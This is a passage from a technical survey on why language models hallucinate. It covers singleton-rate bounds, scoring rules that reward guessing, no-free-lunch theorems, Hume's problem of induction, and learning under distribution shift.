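Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used simple models that choose each item in a film record based only on the item before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed well below the monofact rate, which is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

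They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, repeating a few training examples to make some of the models less calibrated. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. These results support the predicted trade-off, but only for small models and invented facts.

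Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not a general way to avoid hallucination. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about unseen statements, any model that keeps producing statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone doesn't change this. They also point out that this framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks.

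The most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that this would make scientific discovery by a model practically impossible. They assume instead that the training data make some unseen statements more plausible than others, but not necessarily true. If each of these candidates has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on them will average one hallucination per discovery; if the chance is 20%, it will average four. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, training sets with more monofacts, the rare facts associated with errors, also led to more correct predictions of results that the models could not have seen.

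### From writing text to judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive questions and can say "I don't know". They did so by comparing generation with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Half of the texts to be judged come from the training source, which contains only valid texts, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task if it labels a text "valid" whenever it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Writing |V| for the number of valid texts, they prove that

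generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with the total probability the source gives them.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudgement. If the model labels an error "valid", it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's share of the judging task. If it labels valid texts "errors", it gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the source does, so whatever the valid ones don't receive must go to errors.

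For a person whose birthday isn't in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from a wrong one, so on average its judgements are no better than coin tosses. Doubling a misclassification rate of one half gives one, so the whole missing mass turns into errors. With N training examples, and with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

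where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That leaves out the correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the guarantee is about 18% for 100 million examples and only 8% for a million.

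They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much. This model memorises every answer in its training data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training source would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore isn't enough, because a calibrated model copies how often the source abstains, which may have little to do with what the model has learned.

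Both bounds assume training data without errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect real data to make matters worse. The bounds also apply only to models that are close to calibrated. Pretraining pushes models in that direction, because if δ isn't zero, simply rescaling some of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. But other systems can escape. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, though it is a poor model of ordinary text. (Proofs that every language model must hallucinate use other assumptions and a stricter standard.)

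### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that remain on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

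*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

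One proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 80%, to score systems that look up documents before answering, but doesn't tell the systems the penalty.

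The preprint already contained the theorems and the proposal to state penalties. The main addition in *Nature* is an experiment on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This check reduced errors, but it also lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score:

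| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated: without → with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1: without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check also helped when the stated penalty was zero, because the model then used the check to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment shows that a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to reject a method that reduces errors. It doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in existing models comes from such choices.

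Stating a penalty doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of much smaller open models, which responded to the prompt's wording rather than to the stakes. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

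Rewarding abstention during training may work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Getting a model to adjust to different stakes seems harder. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds absent from its training.

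## Why can nothing be guaranteed about unseen cases without assumptions?

A learner can often predict whether a machine is safe at a temperature missing from the machine's log, but only because it assumes that the safe temperatures form one interval. The log can't establish that assumption. If the machine also failed at exactly 23.7 degrees, but nobody had run it at that temperature, the log would be the same.

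### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

Philosophers call the step from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. David Hume asked what justifies it in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves did, and Hume asked what argument leads from the past loaves to the next one.

Hume considered two kinds of argument that the future will resemble the past. Pure logic can't show this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We can easily imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow but tastes of salt. The other kind argues from experience, for instance that expectations based on past experience have usually turned out right so far. But we can draw conclusions about the next case from this record only if the future will resemble the past,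 so the argument is circular. Hume wanted to know what our reliance on experience is based on, though he thought only "a fool or madman" would stop relying on it.

In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. After 100 feedings, the chicken's data fit "the man always feeds me" and "the man feeds me for 100 days" equally well. Russell argues that repetition makes animals and people expect more of the same out of habit, and that whether they have any good reason to expect it is a separate question. Xu retells the story with a turkey to argue for the open-world assumption.

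### Counting the possible worlds

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved similar mathematical results, now known as no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the previous bowls alone, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table shows how many wrong predictions three simple methods make in each history. All three methods predict "tasty" on the first day.

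| What happens | Always predict "tasty" | Predict the same as yesterday | Predict the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible methods is perfect in one history, wrong a third of the time in three, wrong two thirds of the time in three, and always wrong in one. A method's results in a history form a string such as "right, wrong, right". Anyone who knows the method and the string can reconstruct the history, so each of the eight possible strings belongs to exactly one history. One string contains no "wrong", three contain one, three contain two, and one contains three. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

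Suppose bowls are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the kind determines whether a bowl is tasty. A learner has tried six kinds and must predict the other two. Whatever the six known answers are, the two untried kinds could turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of them, exactly one right in two of them, and neither right in the last.

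Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem extends the result to any finite number of kinds and to partly random answers. It concerns only cases outside the training data, since a learner can get the others right by memorising them. Every learner's expected error rate on these unseen cases is exactly one half when averaged uniformly over all the ways the answers could depend on the cases.

### A learner can fail in a closed world too

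Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the theorem that doesn't assume all histories are equally likely, since real ones may not be. For any learner that sees fewer than half as many examples as there are possible cases, some distribution and true rule give it an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This version also rules out uniform guarantees for classes of infinite VC dimension.

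The proof starts with any 2n cases, makes them equally likely, and considers every way of labelling them with two possible answers. After n examples, at least n of the cases remain unseen. For any unseen case v, the labellings can be sorted into pairs that differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer at v under both, and that answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong about v half the time.

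This applies to every unseen case, and unseen cases make up at least half the total, so the learner's error rate averages at least 1/4. An average can't exceed every number in it, so at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error rate of at least 1/4. On that labelling, the error rate must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its expected value would be less than 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/8) = 1/4. The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, and doesn't assume that they are equally likely in reality. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked version.

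The learner in this proof fails even in a closed world. Training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption), so the failure is not caused by a change in distribution.

Another learner could succeed on the same problem. Suppose there are 184,300 equally likely cases and a learner sees 1,843 examples, one for every hundred cases. If every labelling is possible, an extension of the theorem shows that some labelling gives the learner an expected error rate of at least 49.5%, barely better than a coin toss. But if a learner chooses from a million rules and the true rule is one of them, the PAC bound for finite classes guarantees that 1,843 examples will bring its error rate to 1% or less with 99% probability. The theorem still applies to this learner, which can fail badly when the true rule isn't among its million.

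Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learner to prefer some rules to others that fit its data equally well. For a thermometer that shows whole degrees from 0 to 40, there are about 2.2 trillion ways to label the readings "safe" or "unsafe", and only 862 of them have a single unbroken safe range (or none at all). A learner that considers only these 862 can conclude from two safe readings, at 12 and 38 degrees, that the 25 values in between are safe as well. Without that restriction, it can conclude nothing from the two readings about the other 39 values.

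The guarantees of PAC learning depend on two separate assumptions. The closed-world assumption is about where cases come from, and the choice of hypothesis class is about which rules are possible. Either can hold without the other, as in the examples of the vibrating machine and the hotter building.

The closed-world assumption is useful even without a good hypothesis class, because it lets a learner test its rule on data it held back. The held-back cases come from the same source as future ones, so the rule's error rate on them is a fair estimate of its error rate on future cases, whatever the true rule is. A learner with an unsuitable bias will still do badly, but the test can show this.

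### Are all learning methods equally good?

Wolpert concluded from the averaged theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) illustrates this with two scientists who choose from the same list of methods. One uses cross-validation, which means testing each method on held-back data and choosing the one that does best. The other runs the same tests but chooses the method that does worst. Averaged over all possible true rules, the two scientists do equally well on unseen cases.

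Wolpert uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool to show that a method's performance depends on how well the method is aligned with the problems it will meet. He doesn't recommend the second approach or think the real world is uniformly random. Almost every scientist prefers cross-validation, so they must be assuming something about the problems they will meet, but nobody has managed to state that assumption formally.

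Wolpert also argues that the theorems remain relevant even if some problems are more common than others. Knowing that some are more common doesn't tell anyone which method to use, because the common problems could favour either scientist. If we average over all possible distributions of problems, the methods again perform equally well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform average already assumes that learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, the next unfamiliar bowl has a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty however many bowls the learner has tried. All methods then perform equally because there is nothing to learn. Averaging over distributions of problems makes the same assumption at a higher level. Wolpert holds that anyone who prefers a method must show that the world suits it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert must justify the uniform average. They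 also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to entire learning problems.

Their reply is persuasive, partly because a prior can be uniform in more than one way. In the oatmeal example, we could give equal probability to each number of tasty bowls (zero, one, two or three) instead of to each history. TTT then has a probability of 1/4, while TTN has only 1/12, because it shares its 1/4 with TNT and NTT. After two tasty bowls, the third is now tasty with probability 3/4, so past bowls provide evidence about the next one. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz favours a prior of this sort. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. But choosing a prior for future cases based on past experiments is itself induction, so Hume's charge of circularity applies to it.

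The theorems concern methods whose only input is data, which leaves room for Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view that a method can be justified relative to its hypothesis class. Compare a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors with one that picks the rule with the most. For a finite class H and n examples from a closed world, the expected error rate of the first is at most

lowest error rate in the class + √(ln|H| ÷ 2n),

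and that of the second is at least the highest error rate in the class minus the same amount. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this amount is about 2.6 percentage points. The perverse learner can then come out ahead only if the best and worst rules in the class are within about 5.3 points of each other, in which case it hardly matters which rule anyone picks. A similar bound favours cross-validation over its opposite.

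Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how this can be true even though the two learners are equal on average. Under the uniform average, practically every rule in the class has an error rate close to one half, including the best and the worst, so choosing well leads to the same result as choosing badly. A more common explanation is that the bounds count all cases, while Wolpert's theorem counts only unseen ones. That can't be the whole answer, because the difference can be tiny. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the expected error rate over all cases differs from the rate over unseen cases by less than about one in a million.

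Wolpert also objects that bounds of this kind take the true rule as fixed and average over the data sets that the learner might have received. In practice, the learner has a particular data set, and the true rule is unknown. The objection is part of a much older disagreement between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't settle.

Both sides of the disagreement accept that data alone can't justify a prediction about unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their defence leaves open why anyone should trust a particular hypothesis class or the i.i.d. assumption. The reasons will usually come from earlier experience, but learning from that experience also required assumptions, and trying to justify those leads back to Hume's original problem of induction.

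The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one. Assumptions can therefore be local, which is arguably some progress. An engineer who expects a machine to have a single safe range doesn't have to defend the uniformity of nature in general. The engineer needs a reason to believe this machine has such a range, and other people can examine that reason.

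This defence applies less well to deep learning. A large neural network can represent almost any rule, so its hypothesis class excludes very little. Its inductive bias seems to come largely from the training procedure, which tends to find rules that are simple in certain ways. This makes the method hard to separate from the model, and nobody has written down the assumption that would need justifying.

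### Results that don't depend on an average

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) avoids the dispute about averages by comparing the set of situations in which a method succeeds with the set in which it fails. The learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predicts each digit before it appears. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

Every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. Once a successful method has made its last mistake, the rest of the sequence is whatever the method predicts, so the finite stretch up to that point determines the entire sequence. Finite stretches can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sequences on which a given method succeeds can be numbered too. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, meaning that no such numbering can include them all.

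There is also no best method, because for any method, Belot constructs another that succeeds wherever the original does and on any chosen list of further sequences. Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. The first result counts against Wolpert's slogan, because it shows that some methods are better than others in this setting: they succeed wherever the others do and on more sequences.

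A weaker goal allows the learner to keep making mistakes, as long as their share of all its predictions falls to zero. A method that always predicts 1 then succeeds on every sequence whose 0s occur only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and there are uncountably many of these. But the sequences on which a method succeeds are still negligible in a sense that mathematicians call meagre. This can be illustrated by a game in which two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence, one trying to make the method succeed and the other trying to make it fail. The player who wants failure can always win by adding enough wrongly predicted digits on each turn to bring the share of mistakes back up to a half.

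None of this makes failure likely in practice, because the size of a set in these senses is not a probability. If a source produces only sequences that eventually repeat, some method will succeed on all of them, even though they are a negligible part of all possible sequences. But Belot's results show, without averaging over worlds, that a method's success depends on a match between the method and the source.

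### What the theorems do for the open-world argument

Xu uses a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that hallucination is inevitable in an open world. The theorem, which Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about optimization. An optimization method looks for a low or high value of an unknown function and chooses which point to try next. A supervised learner receives a set of examples and has to estimate the function everywhere else. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the optimization theorems "rather different" from their own, although Wolpert stresses that the two fields have a close formal relationship.

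The theorems for supervised learning would have been the better citation, and they support part of Xu's argument. Xu draws two curves through the same training points and correctly argues that nobody can claim one is better without an assumption about the distribution of the test set. But that assumption isn't enough. The learner also needs an assumption about how the answers depend on the cases. For example, someone who knows that all eight kinds of oatmeal are equally common still knows nothing about how the two untried kinds taste.

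The theorems show that for every learner there is some possible world in which it does badly, but the actual world may not be one of them, so errors aren't shown to be inevitable. A learner whose assumptions happen to be true can be right about every case it meets, though it has no guarantee of this in advance. The theorems also hold in closed worlds, so they can't explain why errors should be avoidable there and unavoidable in open ones. To explain that difference, Xu's argument has to rely on the fact that in a closed world, examples keep arriving from the regions where the test cases will fall, and they can eventually correct a bad assumption. In an open world, some test cases may fall where no training example ever will, and a wrong assumption about those cases can survive any amount of training data.

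## What happens to the error rate when test cases come from a different source?

A low error rate on cases from the training source doesn't guarantee a low error rate on cases from another source unless the two sources are related. How much accuracy a learner loses depends on what has changed and on whether its training data still narrow down the answers to the new cases.

### Three kinds of change

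Researchers call a change of source a distribution shift. In one kind, covariate shift, the cases differ but the correct answer to each case stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically, although the same symptoms point to the same disease. Moving the machine to a hotter building is also covariate shift.

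In target shift, the proportion of cases with each answer changes, but the cases with a given answer look the same as before. Suppose 90% of people with some infection have a fever, compared with 10% of everyone else, and 5% of a clinic's patients are infected. Only about a third of the feverish patients then have the infection, so the most accurate rule is to call every patient uninfected, which is wrong 5% of the time. If an epidemic raises the infected share to 30%, fever is still as common as before within each group, but about 79% of feverish patients now have the infection. The old rule is then wrong 30% of the time, while a rule that calls only feverish patients infected would be wrong 10% of the time.

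The correct answers can also change. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions programs that detect illegal images. If the law changes, an image labeled legal in the training data may become illegal, and collecting more of the old examples only reinforces the outdated answer. A learner that keeps receiving feedback may be able to follow such changes if they are gradual. Goldwasser and colleagues call a change in the correct answers "label shift", a name that many other researchers use for target shift.

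Even covariate shift is enough to stop the error rate from falling below a certain level. It seems the mildest of these changes because everything the learner was taught remains true.

### New readings that the old data cannot settle

The machine's log shows that it is unsafe below 10 degrees and safe from 10 to 40. After the move, 10% of the readings fall between 40 and 60 degrees. The rules "safe from 10 to 40" and "safe from 10 to 60" both fit the whole log, but they give different answers for every reading between 40 and 60. Any answer a learner gives for those readings is wrong under one of the two rules. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is 5% or more.

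A longer log from the old building makes no difference. In the closed world, 1,060 readings were enough to bring an interval learner's error rate down to 1% with 99% probability. When test cases come from a different source, even an infinite log would determine the lower limit exactly, but both rules would still fit the readings.

Unlabelled readings from the new building don't help either. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe what a learner knows after infinitely many labelled training cases and infinitely many unlabelled test cases. It knows both distributions, but it knows the true rule only on the support of the training distribution, the region where training cases can occur. It would know exactly how often the new building reaches 50 degrees, but not whether the machine is safe at 50.

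The same problem affects learners that imitate an expert. If the expert's test situations never occur in training, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that even infinite training data cannot determine what the expert would do in them. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then has to make a turn in a blizzard. (A learner that may abstain has a way out.)

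The 5% floor is a worst-case result, and Dong and colleagues think that worst-case analyses give too much weight to hard but rare problems. They instead average over possible problems, weighted by how likely each is. If an engineer has reason to think that "safe from 10 to 60" is four times as likely as the other rule, the best policy is to answer "safe" above 40 degrees. The expected error rate is then 20% of 10%, or 2%. This number is more useful for making a decision, but it depends on the engineer's estimate of the odds, which can't be tested against the log.

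Test cases from an unfamiliar region sometimes don't raise the error rate. In the other machine's log, for example, an unsafe reading at 37 degrees determined the answer for every higher temperature. The effect depends on how much the rules that fit the old data differ in their predictions for the new cases.

### A bound on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turned this idea into a bound. For every rule in a hypothesis class,

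test error rate ≤ training-source error rate + distance + joint error.

The training-source error rate is the rule's error rate on new cases from the same source as the training examples. A learner can estimate it using labelled examples held back from training.

The distance depends on the hypothesis class. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on training cases and at some rate on test cases, and the distance is the largest difference between these rates among all pairs of rules. For example, the rules "safe from 10 to 40" and "safe from 10 to 60" never disagree in the old building but disagree on 10% of readings in the new one. If the distribution below 40 degrees is otherwise unchanged, no pair of intervals has a larger difference, so the distance is 10%.

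The joint error is the smallest sum of error rates on the two sources that any rule in the class achieves. It is zero for the machine, because the true interval makes no mistakes in either building. A learner whose rule is perfect up to 40 degrees therefore has an error rate of at most 10% after the move, and it would reach 10% if it were wrong about every new reading.

To prove the bound, let h be the learner's rule and h* the rule with the smallest joint error. If h is wrong about a test case, then either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The test error rate of h is therefore at most the test error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on test cases. This disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training cases by at most the distance. The rules can disagree on a training case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there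 is at most the sum of their error rates on the training source. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

A more obvious measure of distance compares the probabilities of all possible sets of cases, but it is often far too strict. Suppose the old thermometer shows only odd hundredths of a degree and the new one only even hundredths. No reading can occur in both buildings, so this measure puts the two sources as far apart as possible. But the distance for intervals is only 0.1% if each thermometer's possible readings run from 0 to 40 degrees and are equally likely.

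The learner can estimate the distance without test labels if the class has a finite VC dimension. One way is to train a program to guess which source a case came from. For the machine, the best clue is a reading above 40, which is true of 10% of the new readings and none of the old ones. Estimating the distance from samples adds an allowance for chance to the bound, which is about 3 percentage points for a class of VC dimension 2, with a million unlabelled cases from each source and 99% confidence.

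The distance can be hard to compute even with enough data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that computing distances of this type can take exponential time even for simple classes, such as rules that divide the cases with one flat boundary. Ben-David and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments, but it underestimates the distance, and a valid guarantee needs a figure at least as large as the true one.

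The joint error is the main obstacle because estimating it requires labelled test cases. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with enough of these wouldn't need to adapt a rule from another source. A learner can measure a small training-source error rate and a small distance and still do badly on the test cases if no rule in its class has a low error rate on both sources.

### Why a cleverer learner cannot avoid these conditions

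The bound covers learners that apply their old rule unchanged to the new source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner that uses unlabelled test cases to adjust its rule still needs both a small distance and a small joint error, even under covariate shift. If either condition is missing, then for any learner and any sample sizes there are problems on which the learner's error rate is at least one half with probability at least one half.

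The machine is an example of what goes wrong when the distance is not small. If every reading in the new building is between 40 and 60 degrees, the joint error is still zero and the machine's limits are unchanged. But the two rules that fit the log now disagree on every case, so the floor rises from 5% to 50%.

The odd and even thermometers show what goes wrong without a small joint error. Suppose every reading in the old log is safe, and the even hundredths are either all safe or all unsafe. In both cases the distance is tiny, and covariate shift holds because the correct answer has not changed for any reading that occurred in the old building. The learner again has no way to tell which case it faces.

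The second possibility is implausible for a real machine because we expect neighbouring temperatures to behave alike. That expectation is an assumption about the true rule, separate from covariate shift. The covariate shift assumption, that each case keeps its answer, has few consequences on its own when measurements are so fine that exactly the same case rarely occurs twice. Ben-David and colleagues call covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting because it can't replace either of the other two conditions and adds nothing when both hold.

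### Reweighting the training data

The error rate is easier to control when every case in the test source could also have turned up in training. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a guarantee for covariate shift. If no case is more than K times as probable in the test source as in the training source, a rule's error rate grows by at most a factor of K. For K = 3, a training-source error rate of 0.1% becomes at most 0.3%. A learner that can push its error rate towards zero on the training source can therefore do the same on the test source, without seeing any data from it.

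This guarantee is much less useful if the old error rate can't approach zero. For the vibrating machine, the best single interval, 10 to 40 degrees, was wrong 5% of the time because it includes the dangerous band from 22 to 24. Suppose that in a new building half of the readings fall between 22 and 24 degrees, while the rest are spread evenly over the other temperatures up to 40. The dangerous band is now ten times as probable, so the rule's error rate rises to 50%.

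The learner can do better if it reweights its old data. It gives each training case the weight

weight of x = probability of x in the test source ÷ probability of x in the training source,

which statisticians call the density ratio. A mistake between 22 and 24 degrees now counts ten times, and a mistake anywhere else counts about half. With these weights, the best single interval is 24 to 40, which wrongly rejects the safe temperatures from 10 to 22 but avoids the dangerous band. Its error rate in the new building is about 16%.

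Reweighting works because the weighted share of mistakes in the training data equals, on average, the error rate on the test source. This holds only if every test case has some chance of appearing in the training data. If the test source includes readings above 40 degrees and the log has none, there are no such readings to reweight, and the 5% floor remains.

The method extends to target shift, where, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains, the weight depends only on the answer. In the epidemic, each infected patient in the clinic's old records would count six times and each uninfected one about 0.74 times. To calculate these weights, the clinic has to find out how common the infection has become.

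#### The cost of large weights

Large weights make the estimates noisy. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri give a guarantee for weights of at most M, in which the required sample size grows with M². Without weights, 18,445 examples are enough to estimate one rule's error rate to within a percentage point with 95% confidence. With weights of up to 10, the same formula gives about 1.8 million. The paper also proves a more favourable guarantee that depends mainly on the average squared weight, which may be much smaller than M².

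Sometimes the weights have no upper limit. Suppose training and test cases both follow bell curves with the same centre, but the test cases are spread ten times as widely. Cases far from the centre are then common in testing but very rare in training. The few that appear in training receive enormous weights and largely determine which rule the learner chooses.

Cortes and colleagues simulated a problem of this sort. When the training data were 0.3 times as widely spread as the test data, a learner that used the correct weights was still wrong nearly half the time after 5,000 examples. When the training data were 0.75 times as widely spread, it learned quickly. The weights were unbounded in both cases, but the average squared weight is finite only if the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the test spread. Cortes and colleagues proved that learning can succeed with unbounded weights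 if this average is finite.

The learner usually has to estimate the weights as well. Liu and colleagues first estimate the ratio of each case's probability under the test source to its probability under a mixture of both sources. In an even mixture, each case has at least half of its test probability, so this ratio never exceeds 2 and is easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into the ordinary weight. They prove near-optimal learning rates under conditions on the size and smoothness of the ratios, provided that the number of unlabelled cases grows fast enough relative to the number of labelled ones.

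In simulations reported in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), learners that ignored the shift sometimes did better than learners that reweighted their training data to correct for it, even when the true density ratio was known. This can happen when one rule in the class is good on both sources, because ordinary training will tend to find that rule and reweighting mainly adds noise.

#### When reweighting backfires

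Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, which the learner can't verify without test labels. Ben-David and colleagues constructed a pair of problems that shows the danger. In a version with temperatures, the learner chooses among rules of the form "safe below t". Its log covers 0 to 100 degrees evenly, and the machine is safe below 70, unsafe from 70 to 90, and safe again above 90. All later readings fall between 90 and 100.

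An ordinary learner chooses t = 70, which misclassifies only 10% of the log but every later reading. A learner that reweights ignores readings below 90, chooses t = 100 and makes no mistakes. But if wear has since made the machine unsafe above 90 degrees, the ordinary learner makes no mistakes and the one that reweights is wrong every time. The log and the unlabelled new readings are the same in both cases.

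### Hard problems with shared support

Shared support, bounded weights and covariate shift together can still leave a learner needing an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved this for problems in which some rule in a small known class is perfect on the test source. As Ben-David's slides state the result, there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which the labelled and unlabelled samples together must contain at least

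√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible cases)

examples, even if no case is more than twice as probable in testing as in training. With a trillion possible cases and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 980,000 examples. With 100 yes-or-no features, which allow about 10³⁰ cases, it is more than 10¹⁵. In a closed world, by contrast, about 460 examples are enough to learn a single temperature limit to the same standard, and that class also has VC dimension 1.

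A puzzle about spare parts shows where the difficulty comes from. Of a trillion part numbers, half belong to sound parts and half to faulty ones, without any pattern. The learner has a labelled sample drawn from all the parts. A new supplier then delivers either only sound parts or only faulty ones, and the learner only has to decide which, using an unlabelled sample of the delivery. A single part number that appeared in both samples would give the answer, but with a trillion numbers, even samples of several hundred thousand will probably have none in common.

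The guarantee based on K is uninformative here because "all sound" and "all faulty" are each wrong on half of the training source, and doubling 50% gives a bound of 100%. If the class contained a perfect rule for the training source, the learner could find a good rule from old labelled data alone, with a sample only a constant factor larger than usual.

More encouragingly, Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the large sample can be unlabelled. If the learner had seen nearly every part number in the delivery, a handful of labelled parts would be enough. Unlabelled cases are often much cheaper to collect.

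Another approach is to assume smoothness, meaning that cases close together usually have the same answer. A nearest-neighbour learner can then use answers from the old source to predict answers for the new one. Ben-David's slides give a guarantee for this method under covariate shift with bounded weights. With d features, halving the part of the error that shrinks with more data takes 2^(d+1) times as many examples, or 2,048 times as many for d = 10.

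### How much accuracy is lost in practice

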